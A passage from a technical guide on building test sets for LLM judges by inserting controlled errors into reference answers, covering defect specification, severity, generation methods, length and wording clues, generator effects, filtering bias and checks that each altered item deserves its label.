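No one seems to have published a rerun of the 18 alterations on current models, but newer studies using other methods have found similar problems. Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, used texts that people had rated on several aspects. They separated texts with similar ratings across all aspects from texts whose rating on the target aspect differed from their other ratings. A judge that confuses the aspects should do worse on the second group.

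All ten models they tested did so on at least some aspects. GPT-5.4 Mini had the best overall result, but its correlation with human ratings still differed by an average of 0.15 between the two groups. The difference was statistically significant for 13 of the 18 aspects across four tasks, and in each of those 13 the judge did worse on the second group. Explicitly telling the judge to ignore other aspects barely changed the average gap, which went from 0.183 to 0.186 for Llama 3.3, from 0.161 to 0.163 for Gemma 3 and from 0.164 to 0.161 for Qwen 3. Removing irrelevant remarks from the judge's written reasoning before it gave a score worked better, reducing the gap to 0.164 for Llama 3.3, 0.142 for Gemma 3 and 0.139 for Qwen 3.

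Reversing a criterion tests more directly whether judges follow it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of rubrics for medical conversations, kept each answer the same but reversed the meaning of the criterion. The verdict should also have reversed, but it did for only 16.8% of answers from Gemma and 32.2% of answers from LLaMA. Some of the reversed criteria may have been faulty, because a small model, Mistral-7B, wrote them and the researchers describe only a manual qualitative check.

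People also let their score for one aspect influence their score for another, which psychologists call the halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared 12 LLM judges with human graders of student essays. On the two essay sets where judges and people used the same scoring form, no judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected of the two human raters. So some of this confusion is ordinary, and people who check a builder's predictions may be prone to it too.

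If an edit meant to change one aspect of an answer also changes another, it can produce the same scores as a judge that confuses the two aspects. The builder can tell which happened only by checking the edit itself. Chen and colleagues included such a check in their test of whether judges notice scientific claims that go beyond the evidence. A separate model rejected any edit that changed both a claim's scope (how many situations it covers) and its strength (how firmly it is stated). Changing "in this basin" to "in all basins" widens the scope, while changing "may improve" to "substantially and consistently improves" raises the strength.

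Three annotators then read the surviving pairs without knowing which sentence had been edited. They confirmed the intended change in 246 of 288 cases, but the rate varied widely between operations. They confirmed all 25 edits that extended a claim to a new domain, but only 26 of the 45 that restated a single observation as a general property, even though that operation was clearly defined. In the other 19 cases, they mostly agreed that the claim had not changed.

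With false alarms held at a similar level, the seven judges detected changes in scope more often than changes in strength, by an average of 12 percentage points. Combining the two into a single aspect called "overclaiming" would have hidden this difference.

### Severity levels

A severity level is how much a defect is meant to damage the answer. Without severity levels, a test can't distinguish a judge that ignores only trivial slips from one that also ignores serious errors.

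Levels are easiest to order within one type of defect. For example, a summary with three wrong names is worse than the same summary with only two of them. Hu and colleagues extended this idea to mixed errors in their 2025 test set. They had OpenAI's o1 model insert one error into the reference, then a second into the result, and so on. As long as no later edit removes or corrects an earlier error, each version is worse than the one before it, so the builder doesn't have to decide which single error is worst.

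Different kinds of defects are much harder to compare. In a safety manual, a missing sentence may be worse than a wrong name, but not in a biography. Even the six-level scale that Eigler and colleagues used moves from vaguer wording to missing details to false ones. Using it therefore requires assuming that a vague answer is better than a slightly wrong one.

Written examples for each level can help. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), which rates the severity of language models' errors, uses nine levels from 0 to 4. A date that is off by one but doesn't matter scores 0.5, the wrong year for a major event scores 2, and an answer built around a wrong central claim scores 3. In a small pilot with human ratings, only six of the nine levels were reliably distinguishable, so a finer scale may just add noise.

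Severity is also easy to confuse with obviousness. Dating the Moon landing to 1869 is further from the truth than dating it to 1968, but a judge could reject 1869 as absurd without knowing the right year. A judge that catches more errors at higher severity levels may only be catching the implausible ones. The test's builder can avoid this by keeping the false value equally plausible at every level and varying how much the answer depends on it.

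### Choosing defects that models actually make

A simple program can insert spelling mistakes, and they caused the largest drop in grammaticality in Hu and colleagues' test. But current models rarely misspell words, so a test set with many spelling mistakes would give a judge credit for catching errors that seldom appear in the answers it will grade.

Sai and colleagues based several of their templates on known failures instead. Dialogue systems often defaulted to replies such as "I'm sorry, can you repeat?", and captioning systems tended to give the genders and objects most common in their training data. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), which tests judges of AI research agents, lists published studies that describe each of its error types, such as incomplete coverage and citations that don't support a claim. In medicine, *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) accepts an inserted error only if it is of the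 intended type, fits the text grammatically and could plausibly change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

The best source of defects for a particular product is probably the product's own answers. A builder can take a random sample of them, have people who know the subject mark the mistakes, group the mistakes by kind, and use the most common and most harmful kinds as the defects. The list will still leave out errors the readers miss, so it helps to give them the source documents and enough time to check each claim.

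### Specifying one defect

It is best to write down the definition before altering any answers, so that the results can't influence it. Here is a specification for the wrong year in the Apollo 11 example.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Aspect | Factual accuracy |
| Suitable references | The question asks when an event happened. The answer gives the year exactly once, and an independent source confirms it. |
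| Operation | Replace the year with one that is one to three years earlier or later. Change nothing else. |
| Scores that should fall | Factual accuracy and overall quality |
| Scores that should stay the same | Coherence, relevance, instruction following and grammar |
| Severity | Substantial, because the false claim answers the question itself |
| Exclusions | Sources disagree about the year. The answer contains another date, an age, an interval or a weekday that conflicts with the new year. The new year makes the event impossible. |

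The exclusions need to be specific enough to check. Chen and colleagues wanted harmless padding for their neutral edits, but their generator kept adding phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim. Annotators judged that 67% of the first 46 padded sentences had changed the claim. Three revisions of the instructions failed to fix this, but a program that searched for a fixed list of such phrases cut the share to 11%.

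The original two-sentence answer about Apollo 11 meets the specification, and changing 1969 to 1968 produces a usable item. The version that mentions Kennedy's speech doesn't meet it, because the eight-year interval would conflict with the new date. If a judge lowers its coherence score for the usable item, the judge is probably wrong, because the new year conflicts with nothing else in the answer. Coherence defects need their own specification. For reordered sentences, it would exclude any passage where words such as "then" or "four days later" would make the reordered text false.

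## Producing the altered answers

Once a defect has been specified, a program that follows fixed rules, a human editor, or a language model with instructions can insert it. The choice affects the cost and which accidental clues end up in the altered answers.

### Fixed rules

A rule-based generator searches the reference answer for something it can change, such as a year or a verb, then changes it and records where. The table shows three rules applied to the Apollo 11 answer.

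| Rule | Altered answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Swap a number | Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on 20 July 1968. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin walked on the surface, while Michael Collins stayed in orbit. | One false date |
| Negate a verb | Apollo 11 did not land on the Moon on 20 July 1969. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin walked on the surface, while Michael Collins stayed in orbit. | False, but the two sentences now seem to contradict each other |
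| Reorder sentences | Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin walked on the surface, while Michael Collins stayed in orbit. Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969. | Every fact survives, and many readers wouldn't mind the order |

Even the number rule needs limits. If a program can change any number, it might turn "Apollo 11" into "Apollo 12", which makes the astronauts' names wrong as well. Swapping two names may not introduce an error at all, as when "Armstrong and Aldrin" becomes "Aldrin and Armstrong".

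In *DEMETR*, Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) inserted errors into translations to test metrics, the programs that score machine translation. They used Google Translate to translate 100 sentences from each of ten languages into English and corrected poor translations by hand. They then made about 1,000 altered copies for each of 31 types of error. These types cover accuracy (a wrong number), fluency (a wrong tense), typography (a missing full stop) and omissions that damage both meaning and grammar. An error is minor if readers can easily recover the meaning, major if details go missing, and critical if crucial information is missing or false.

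Much of this work needed people. A program could repeat a word or swap two neighbouring words without help. It could also replace names, but a person checked the results. People changed the numbers and negations by hand, keeping each new number plausible and consistent with the rest of the sentence. For example, changing 1920 to 1940 in "from 1920 to 1930" would produce an impossible period.

The team also included four baselines: an empty text, an unrelated translation, a shuffled translation and the human translation itself. COMET-QE, a metric that uses just the foreign sentence and its translation, scored the real translation above an unrelated one only about half the time, which casts doubt on its results for subtler errors. A test of LLM judges can include baselines such as an empty answer or an answer to a different question with almost no extra work.

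Of the 14 metrics, PRISM was the most accurate, scoring the original above the altered translation 98.9% of the time. BLEU did so 78.7% of the time. To compare the sizes of the drops, Karpinska and colleagues used a ratio:

z = (S(t) − S(t′)) / (S(t) − S(empty))

Here S is the metric's score, t is the original translation and t′ is the altered one. A z of 1 means that the error lowered the score as much as deleting the whole translation would. BERTScore gave the altered version a lower score 98.1% of the time, so its accuracy looked excellent, but it penalised putting the sentence in lower case about seven times as heavily as a wrong number (average z of 0.33 and 0.044 respectively).

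### Human editors

A human editor can read the whole answer before choosing an edit. In the Apollo 11 answer, an editor might swap Aldrin and Collins, so that Collins walks on the Moon and Aldrin stays in orbit. The length, grammar and vocabulary stay the same, and nothing else in the answer exposes the error.

Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2022) combined manual and automatic methods to produce the 36,476 translation examples in *ACES*, which cover 146 language pairs and 68 kinds of problem. The automatic methods made this breadth possible. One rule replaces part of a word at random to make a nonsense word, which works in any language. They made some subtler errors by hand, which they could do only in languages they spoke. For example, they changed "might end" to "will end", and swapped the drinks in a sentence about coffee in the morning and chamomile tea at night.

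Amrhein and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, searching machine translations for real errors and correcting the faulty words. The original translation became the wrong version and the corrected one the good version, which gives a minimal pair with an error that a system actually made. They did this for only four language pairs. Someone building a test could do the same with a chatbot's wrong answer by correcting one claim, but the mistakes have to be found first.

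A test set with broad coverage is harder to check. Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2023), in a second *ACES* paper, note that people verified every example in DEMETR, while their own set covers more languages and kinds of error.

### Language models with instructions

A language model can make edits that are hard to write as rules, and it costs much less than a human editor. The prompt needs to be narrow. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), the prompt contains a mathematics problem, its worked solution, one named type of mistake, and an instruction to put one mistake in a given step and reach a different final answer. The model returns the altered steps, the number of the faulty step, the type of mistake, a description of it and the new answer.

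For the wrong-year defect in the Apollo 11 answer, the prompt could include the specification given earlier, followed by these instructions:

- Make the specified change and no other.
- Copy every other word and punctuation mark exactly, and keep the answer the same length.
- Report the old words, the new words and the reason the new claim is false, in fields separate from the answer.
- Do not hint that the text is wrong. Add no notes or emphasis, and avoid words such as "supposedly".
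- If the answer does not meet the specification, return it unchanged and say why.

The separate fields keep the explanation out of the text the judge sees. The last instruction gives the model an alternative to forcing an error into an unsuitable answer.

It is often safer to ask the model for only the replacement words and have a program insert them into the reference, because then nothing else can change. This works for a wrong name or date, but not for incoherence spread over several sentences. Either way, a program can compare the altered answer with the reference to confirm that only the reported words differ. Confirming that the new claim is false requires a separate check.

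A mixture of methods is probably best for most test sets. Rules work well for changing dates and numbers in predictable positions, and a model works well for errors that require rewriting. Human editors are worth paying for when an error depends on specialist knowledge, or when the model keeps damaging other parts of the answer.

### Editing a reference or writing a new answer

A model can also write a wrong answer from scratch. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *HaluEval*, used ChatGPT to produce 30,000 false or unsupported texts this way, with 10,000 each for question answering, dialogue and summarisation. (A separate part of HaluEval contains 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT responses that people labelled.)

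For question answering, the prompt supplied a question, the right answer and some background knowledge. It asked for a wrong answer that sounded plausible, and described four ways to go wrong:

- contradicting the background knowledge or inventing facts
- misunderstanding the question
- being too general or too specific
- drawing a conclusion that the knowledge did not support

The prompt included examples, such as replacing "U.S. Highway 60" with "U.S. Highway 70", and said the wrong answer should be at most about five words longer than the right one. Li and colleagues generated one answer by giving ChatGPT the whole prompt at once, and another by giving it the instructions in stages over a conversation. ChatGPT then chose between the two.

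Keeping the more plausible of the two candidates was meant to make the test harder. But the selection prompt asked ChatGPT for the "best and correct" answer. If one candidate happened to be right, this wording would have encouraged ChatGPT to choose it, so the selection step could favour answers that were meant to be wrong but were correct.

Writing a wrong answer from scratch can still produce a minimal pair when the answer is as short as a road number, but it usually doesn't when the answer is longer. For example, a new wrong answer about Apollo 11 might be: "The mission reached the lunar surface in the summer of 1968, and Neil Armstrong became the first person to walk there." The year is wrong, but the answer also omits Aldrin, drops the exact date and has a different style. If a judge rejects it, the tester can't tell which of these differences mattered.

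Failures are also harder to detect when a model writes the altered answer from scratch. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) points out that a failed answer may look like any other short answer. When a model instead fails to edit a reference, a program can often detect that nothing changed.

### Clues that give the altered answer away

Length is the easiest clue to measure. Friel and Sanyal (2023) found in *ChainPoll* that HaluEval's wrong answers to questions averaged 66 characters and the right ones 14. That gap is roughly nine words, well over the limit in the prompt. About 90% of the right answers had fewer than 25 characters, compared with 5% of the wrong ones. On a set with equal numbers of each, a program using length alone could reject every answer of 25 characters or more and be right about 92.5% of the time.

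Answer length can still reveal which answers are wrong. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) reports on 15,443 pairs from PhantomDataset, each with a right and a wrong answer about company filings. The wrong answers averaged 76.5 words and the right ones 35.0. The shortest wrong answer had 28 words, while the median right answer had 25, so at least half of the right answers were shorter than every wrong one. The presence of a number was a much weaker clue, since 71.1% of wrong answers and 66.9% of right ones contained one.

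*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that wrong answers from the Mistral model also tended to be longer in ordinary question answering, where no errors have been inserted, and that length alone often performed as well as more complicated detectors. A judge that distrusts long answers may therefore do reasonably well on real output, but a test of whether it can find a false claim should not reward this.

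Right and wrong answers can also differ systematically in wording. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) used a simple measure of word overlap with the reference answer as a baseline for detecting wrong answers. On HaluEval, this baseline reached an AUROC of 0.98, where AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one (0.5 is guessing). Word overlap can therefore produce a nearly perfect score on HaluEval without any check of the facts. However, the baseline uses the reference, so its score doesn't show that a judge without the reference could do the same.

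A model's wording can also reveal the error it inserts. In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated pairs of conversations in which an assistant makes a mistake in one turn. They told the generator to give that turn the same tone and length as the others, and banned phrases such as "stepping outside the scope for a moment".

The best way to remove differences in style is to rewrite the reference before inserting the error. The builder has the generator rephrase the reference without changing its claims, checks the result, and then inserts the error into a copy. The test uses the rephrased reference in place of the original, so both answers have the generator's style.

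Matching also helps when a defect adds text. In the earlier example, the irrelevant sentence about the Saturn V rocket made the altered answer longer than the reference. The builder could add a relevant sentence of the same length to the reference, such as "Armstrong stepped out first, and Aldrin followed him about twenty minutes later." Then a judge's preference for long answers would not favour either version.

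The builder can check for remaining clues by training a simple classifier to tell altered answers from references using only surface features, such as length, punctuation and common phrases. If the classifier does better than chance on items it has not seen, the test still contains clues that a judge could exploit.

In pairwise comparison, a minimal pair reveals where the error is, because the two answers differ in only one place. Tang and colleagues therefore generated the good and bad conversations separately but gave both the same opportunity to go wrong. For example, if the bad assistant invents an answer that the source doesn't contain, the good assistant also gets an unanswerable question but says it doesn't know. This is closer to comparing two real conversations, but other differences between them can affect the verdict. For a test that has to identify which defect the judge missed,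 minimal pairs still seem better, preferably with each answer scored separately.

### When the generator and the judge are related

The test may be circular if one model inserts the errors and the same model, or another from its family, judges them. The errors may be unusually easy for the judge to detect, because it has the same knowledge that the generator used to make them. They may also be unusually hard, because a false claim that seems plausible to the generator is likely to seem plausible to a related judge. The errors in HaluEval may be unusually hard for ChatGPT, which wrote the wrong answers, selected the most plausible ones and was then among the models tested on them.

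*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* most directly measures how judges' performance depends on which model writes the errors. GPT-4o wrote the flawed answers in the paper's main test set. For 200 of the items, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote new ones, with the questions, correct answers and prompts kept the same. All seven judges did worse on Claude's errors, by an average of 17.8 percentage points. For invented facts, the drops ranged from 22 to 40 points.

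This large generator effect apparently arose because Claude's errors were harder than GPT-4o's, especially for weaker judges. It doesn't look like favouritism within model families. If the GPT judges had found GPT-4o's errors unusually easy, they should have lost more than unrelated judges when Claude wrote the errors. But GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each lost about 24 points on average across the five measures, while Llama-3.3-70B, which is related to neither generator, lost about 25. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost the least (about 10 points), but it was also the strongest judge on the main set, and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost more than either Gemini model.

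The rankings were more stable than the scores. The judges' order was identical for invented facts and similar for reversed logic (rank correlation 0.91) and overclaiming (0.84). For omissions the correlation was only 0.25, but the judges' scores were too close together for the order to mean much.

*HalluPeer* (2026) found a much smaller effect with detectors trained on errors that Qwen3-32B had inserted into scientific peer reviews. When Mistral-Small-3.1 or Llama-3.3-70B inserted the errors instead, the detectors' F1 scores on the main task changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that were correct. The two results don't conflict, because these detectors were specially trained rather than general models given a judging prompt. Together, the results suggest that builders have to measure the generator effect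 for each test set.

The practical remedy is to use at least two generators from different developers, with the same specification and references, and to report the results for each separately, since a pooled score would hide the effect. A ranking that holds across generators is much more convincing. Errors made by rules or people give a useful third comparison, because no judge is related to their source.

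### Making the errors harder

If every judge catches nearly every error, the test can't distinguish between them and needs harder items. On the main set in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, for example, most judges scored above 90% on most measures. Even in harder items, the altered answer still has to be clearly worse than the reference answer.

Asking a model to rate how hard the errors are to detect doesn't work very well. GPT-4o rated each flawed answer in that set for subtlety on a five-point scale, and the researchers regenerated those below 4 up to three times. But the correlation between the subtlety ratings and the judges' accuracy was only −0.115. GPT-4o also rated Claude's errors as about equally subtle (3.88 on average, compared with 3.82), although they were much harder to detect.

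A better approach is to make the error harder to find while leaving the false claim clearly false. The builder can choose a closer but still wrong value, place the error in a longer answer, or remove other facts that would expose it. For reference-guided scoring, Amrhein and colleagues offer another option with three levels of difficulty, here for a wrong name in a sentence about musicians:

1. The good translation is a paraphrase of the reference, and the wrong one is the same paraphrase with "Madonna" changed to "Garza".
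2. The good translation is worded much like the reference, and the wrong one is the reference itself with the name changed.
3. The good translation is worded very differently from the reference, and the wrong one is again the reference with the name changed.

At level 3, a judge that relies on shared wording will prefer the wrong translation. The name is equally wrong at every level, so the label is equally certain at each. However, the two translations at levels 2 and 3 are no longer a minimal pair.

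Adding other strengths and weaknesses is riskier because the label then depends on how much each change matters. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to add a small flaw to the correct answer and one or two true statements to the flawed answer, producing 139 harder items. On the 30 items where the inserted error was a missing qualification, five of the seven judges preferred the supposedly worse answer more than 60% of the time. They may have missed the omission, or the extra facts may have made up for it.

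### Keeping only the items that a judge fails

Running a judge on a large set and keeping only the items it gets wrong makes that judge look worse than equally good ones and raises the share of wrong labels. Suppose a set has 100 altered answers, but five of the edits are harmless and therefore have the wrong label. Judge A misses 15 of the 95 real errors and correctly leaves the five harmless edits alone, so the test records 20 failures. If the builder keeps only those 20 items, judge A scores zero and the share of wrong labels rises from 5% to 25%. An equally good judge B whose mistakes are unrelated to A's would score about 13 out of 20.

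In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four older language-understanding datasets with each of 18 models in turn, removing the items that simple classifiers could solve using that model's internal representations. On one dataset, most models had scored between 80% and 90%, but after filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. The ranking of the models depended on which model was used for filtering, and models built on the same base as that model did disproportionately badly. Filtering also left a higher proportion of items on which human annotators had disagreed.

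Using several judges as the filter helps only partly. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* includes a filtered set of 245 items that at least one of its seven judges got wrong. On invented facts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 outscored GPT-4o-mini by 30 points in the full set (97% to 67%) and by about 80 points in the filtered set (92% to 12.5%). The filter exaggerated the difference because many of the failures used to select items were GPT-4o-mini's.

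Wrong labels are a particular risk when a model inserts the errors and no one checks them. *Delulu* (2026) used Claude Sonnet to generate about 40,000 code completions that were meant to be faulty, and tested judges on them before running the code. The paper warns that some completions may have been valid, so a judge that correctly accepted one would have been marked wrong. Tang and colleagues found that wrong labels were concentrated among the items that judges most often failed, and removed the hardest items from their test. This makes the labels more accurate overall, but it may also remove real errors that almost every judge misses. Having people review those items would be better, if the builder can afford it.

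If filtering is unavoidable, the judges used as filters and closely related models should not take part in the later comparison. Easy items are also worth keeping. Amrhein and colleagues did not filter ACES by difficulty, partly so that developers would notice if a metric became worse at something it could already do. When they reran the test in 2023, some metrics had got worse since the previous year, and even those that improved overall did not improve in every category.

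## Checking that each item deserves its label

An altered answer is labeled "worse than the reference" even if the edit didn't make it worse. In that case, a judge that correctly rates it as no worse loses a point. The test's builder therefore has to check the items before running any judge on them.

### How a label can be false

The table gives five ways an edit to the Apollo 11 answer could produce a false label.

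| Problem | Example | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | The generator reports changing the year, but the answer still gives 1969 | Equal |
| The text changed but its quality didn't | "20 July 1969" becomes "July 20, 1969" | Equal |
| The edit improved the answer | A sentence meant to be irrelevant explains that Collins stayed behind to fly the command module | The altered answer is arguably better |
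| The edit damaged the wrong aspect | Moving a sentence to hurt coherence puts the events in a false order | Worse, but for factual accuracy |
| The reference was already wrong | The reference gave 1968, and the edit changed it to 1967 | Both are wrong |

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 to insert serious errors into machine-learning papers. Some of the edits only restated an assumption or limitation already in the paper, so they changed the text without making the paper worse.

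*Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) used Llama 3 70B to remove stray spaces from corrected sentences. In fewer than 10% of the examples, the model also changed something else, and most of those changes seemed to fix mistakes that a human annotator had missed.

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an edit that caused a different error from the one intended. The edit was meant to change the size of 5 × 10⁻⁶ but produced "5 × 10⁻¹² 10⁻⁶". A reviewer could report the broken notation without noticing that the value was wrong.

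References can be faulty even after passing an automatic check. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) examined 587 medical AI agent runs that a benchmark's own grader had accepted. In nine of them, the agent was right not to place an order but had never looked up the laboratory result that justified the decision. If a builder used one of those runs as a reference and tried to insert a skipped laboratory check, the original would already contain that error.

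In mutation testing, software testers put small faults into a program to see whether its tests catch them. Some of the altered programs, called equivalent mutants, behave exactly like the original. For example, changing "i < 10" to "i != 10" makes no difference in a loop that counts up from 0 in steps of one. According to *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), between 4% and 39% of mutants are equivalent, and no algorithm can identify every one. If equivalent mutants stay in the count, even a perfect set of tests can't score 100%. Edits that change nothing important are even harder to identify in prose, because two answers can be equally good without meaning exactly the same thing.

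### A language gap that didn't exist

Broken items can produce convincing results. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, by Serkan Ballı, describes an attempt to compare LLM judges in Turkish and English. For each Turkish item, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was given the start of a Wikipedia article and wrote a faithful answer and a wrong one. The English pairs came from HaluEval. The judges were DeepSeek, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

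GLM scored 0.96 in English but only 0.64 in Turkish. Its Turkish score was 0.54 on the first 50 items and was still low when Ballı increased the number to 500. The 95% confidence interval was then 0.60 to 0.68, so the low score was very unlikely to be due to chance.

The three judges' scores seemed to depend on how well they handled Turkish. The scores matched their general ability in the language, and technical reports suggested that GLM had seen relatively little Turkish in training.

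A controlled experiment then used Gemini as the generator. GLM scored 1.00 on Gemini's items and 0.61 on a set of 200 from DeepSeek. This looked like a real interaction between the generator and the judge. A later comparison showed that DeepSeek's wrong answers averaged about two words and Gemini's about 45. Ballı took this to mean that very short answers were hardest for the judge with the weakest Turkish.

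Then Ballı read the raw answers. An audit found that 81.0% of DeepSeek's wrong answers stopped partway through a polite opening such as "Tabii ki" ("of course"). Another 12.2% repeated the faithful answer word for word, and the remaining 6.8% were also unusable fragments.

The cause was a five-token output limit in the code. It was set for the judges, which only had to reply "A" or "B", but DeepSeek's answers went through the same function. Gemini's answers went through separate code without the limit, which is why changing the generator seemed to matter. Ballı raised the limit for writing answers to 300 tokens and told the model to leave out introductory phrases.

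| Measure on DeepSeek's Turkish items | Five-token limit | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Valid wrong answers | 0% | 98.8% |
| Average length of wrong answers | 2.1 words | 20.0 words |
| GLM, selection accuracy | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| GLM, factual accuracy | 0.845 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek, factual accuracy | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Majority of the three judges, factual accuracy | 0.962 | 1.00 |

(Factual accuracy is how often the judge chose the faithful answer. The paper treats selection accuracy as a similar measure, but its methods section defines selection as how often a judge made the same choice when the answers were labelled A and B as when they were labelled 1 and 2.)

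The second GLM score comes from only 80 items, but it is 1.00, so there is no gap left to explain. The majority vote had looked fine throughout, so a tester who used only the panel's verdicts might never have suspected a problem.

The fault also distorted a real effect, because cutting answers short could reverse a judge's apparent preference. Ballı measured how often each judge preferred an answer formatted as a bullet point to the same answer in plain text. DeepSeek chose the bullet 43% of the time when the Turkish answers were one or two words long, and 81% of the time when they had 16 words or more. GLM's rate fell from 89% to 65%.

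A fault can even improve the score a tester is watching. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a program that automatically rewrote a judge's prompt replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped returning usable scores, and the software silently recorded a 3 each time. Human raters' scores were closer to 3 than to the judge's earlier 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The program selected the broken prompt as the best one, and only a human audit caught the mistake.

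### The test oracle problem

None of the extra data, the plausible cause or the controlled experiment revealed the five-token limit, because all three concerned the judges' verdicts rather than the items. Ballı explains this with the test oracle problem from software testing. A test oracle is any means of deciding whether a program's output is correct. Many programs have no easy one, so someone has to redo the work or read the output carefully.

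Testers can sometimes check a relationship between two outputs instead. A tester may not know the sine of 1.234 to 100 digits, but can check that the program gives the same value for π − 1.234. Similarly, if a fixed rule was used to alter a reference answer, the builder can apply the rule to the reference again and compare the results. *BabelJudge* (2026), for example, uses rules that drop sentences from the end, shuffle sentences, change numbers, remove capitalised words or repeat sentences. Shuffling a one-sentence answer leaves it unchanged, which a text comparison will detect.

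Ballı tested such a comparison on 50 Turkish sentences containing numbers. A program was supposed to replace the first number in each sentence but was set to skip 20 sentences at random. Comparing each output with its source caught all 20 skipped sentences and correctly passed the other 30, with no model calls or human reading.

This result is true almost by definition, because the 20 skipped sentences were identical to their sources. The comparison proves that a text changed, but not that it got worse. It would pass "July 20, 1969" and an edit that corrected a mistake in the reference.

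Whether a label can be checked depends on whether the altered answer has a source to compare it with, and it does when a model edits a reference. Ballı instead distinguishes rules, which come with an oracle, from wrong answers written by a model, which don't. Even in the faulty Turkish set, comparing each wrong answer with its faithful partner would have caught the 12.2% that were copies.

The comparison can also catch a model that misquotes the text it is editing. In *FLAWS*, the generator returned both the original passage and its replacement. Xi and colleagues kept an edit only if a program found a passage in the paper that closely matched the quoted original (similarity above 0.9). This check removed 402 of 3,373 edits by Gemini 2.5 Pro (12%) and 364 of 1,722 by GPT-5 (21%).

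### How many items to read

Reading a few items is the quickest way to find a fault as widespread as the five-token limit. Suppose a share p of the items is faulty. A random item is sound with probability 1 − p, so the probability that all n items in a random sample are sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a probability of at least C of seeing one or more faulty items, the builder needs:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

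Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

If 30% of items are faulty, the builder needs to read 13 to have a 99% chance of finding at least one faulty item, since ln(0.01) / ln(0.7) = 12.9.

| Share of faulty items | Items to read for 95% confidence | Items to read for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 7 |
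| 30% | 9 | 13 |
| 20% | 14 | 21 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |

Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 items for each combination of generator, language and prompt. That is enough to find a major breakdown, but it can easily miss rarer faults. If 10% of the items are faulty, a sample of 20 will contain no faulty items about 12% of the time, and if 5% are faulty, about 36% of the time.

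The samples should be separate because a fault may affect only one group. If every item with one of ten equally common defects is faulty, only 10% of the whole set is faulty. A random sample of thirteen items from the whole set would miss the fault about a quarter of the time, whereas a single item from the affected group would reveal it.

The formula also assumes that the reader recognises every faulty item. If the reader notices only half of them, a 30% fault rate is effectively 15%, and the sample has to grow from 13 to 29 items.

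### An order for the checks

It makes sense to run the cheap checks first, so that people don't spend time on answers that a program could have rejected.

| Check | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Text comparison | Unchanged answers and unreported changes | Changes that do no harm, and mistakes in the reference |
| Length and duplicate statistics | Cut-off answers, stock phrases and repeated text | Fluent answers of normal length with no real error |
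| A second model | Many harmless edits and side effects | Cases that the model also misunderstands |
| Human review | Edits that don't deserve a lower score | Errors outside the reviewers' knowledge, or ones they have been primed to accept |

The builder should compare answer lengths within each group as well as across the whole set, and count altered answers that are identical to each other, start with the same phrase or contain fewer than three words. Most model providers also report whether an answer stopped because it reached the token limit. This is worth checking with reasoning models, whose hidden reasoning can use up the limit before the answer begins. These statistics help only if someone follows them up. The two-word average in the Turkish set was a clear warning, but it became part of the explanation for a false result.

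A second model can read every item, but it has to be asked specific questions. Nguyen and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to insert errors into scientific papers and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check them. Claude answered four yes-or-no questions about each edit: whether the new text was well formed, whether the paper contained evidence to judge it by, whether the edit contradicted that evidence, and whether it looked like just a typo or cosmetic change. A fixed rule turned the answers into a decision to keep or reject the edit.

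Then one of the researchers audited 40 of the surviving errors, ten of each type. Thirty-three were valid, two weren't errors and five were ambiguous. With a sample this small, the true share of valid errors could plausibly be between about 68% and 91%. The auditor also saw the generator's explanation and the evidence from Claude, which may have made the edits look more convincing.

A model seems to be a weak filter for its own edits. In *FLAWS*, a fresh copy of the generator rejected fewer than 1% of the edits as invalid. When people checked 59 of the final errors from each generator, they rejected six of Gemini's (10%) and two of GPT-5's (3%). Several of the rejected errors restated existing limitations, which Xi and colleagues had specifically told the filter to reject. A later step removed every error that the generator could find again. This probably raised the share of false labels,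 as filtering for hard items tends to do.

A verifier from another developer is therefore a better choice. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared the mistakes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 made when checking work against a list of requirements. On average, their mistakes overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. The models sometimes accepted partial evidence as full compliance and sometimes added requirements that weren't on the list. Two different verifiers should catch more bad items than one, and the items they disagree on are good candidates for human review.

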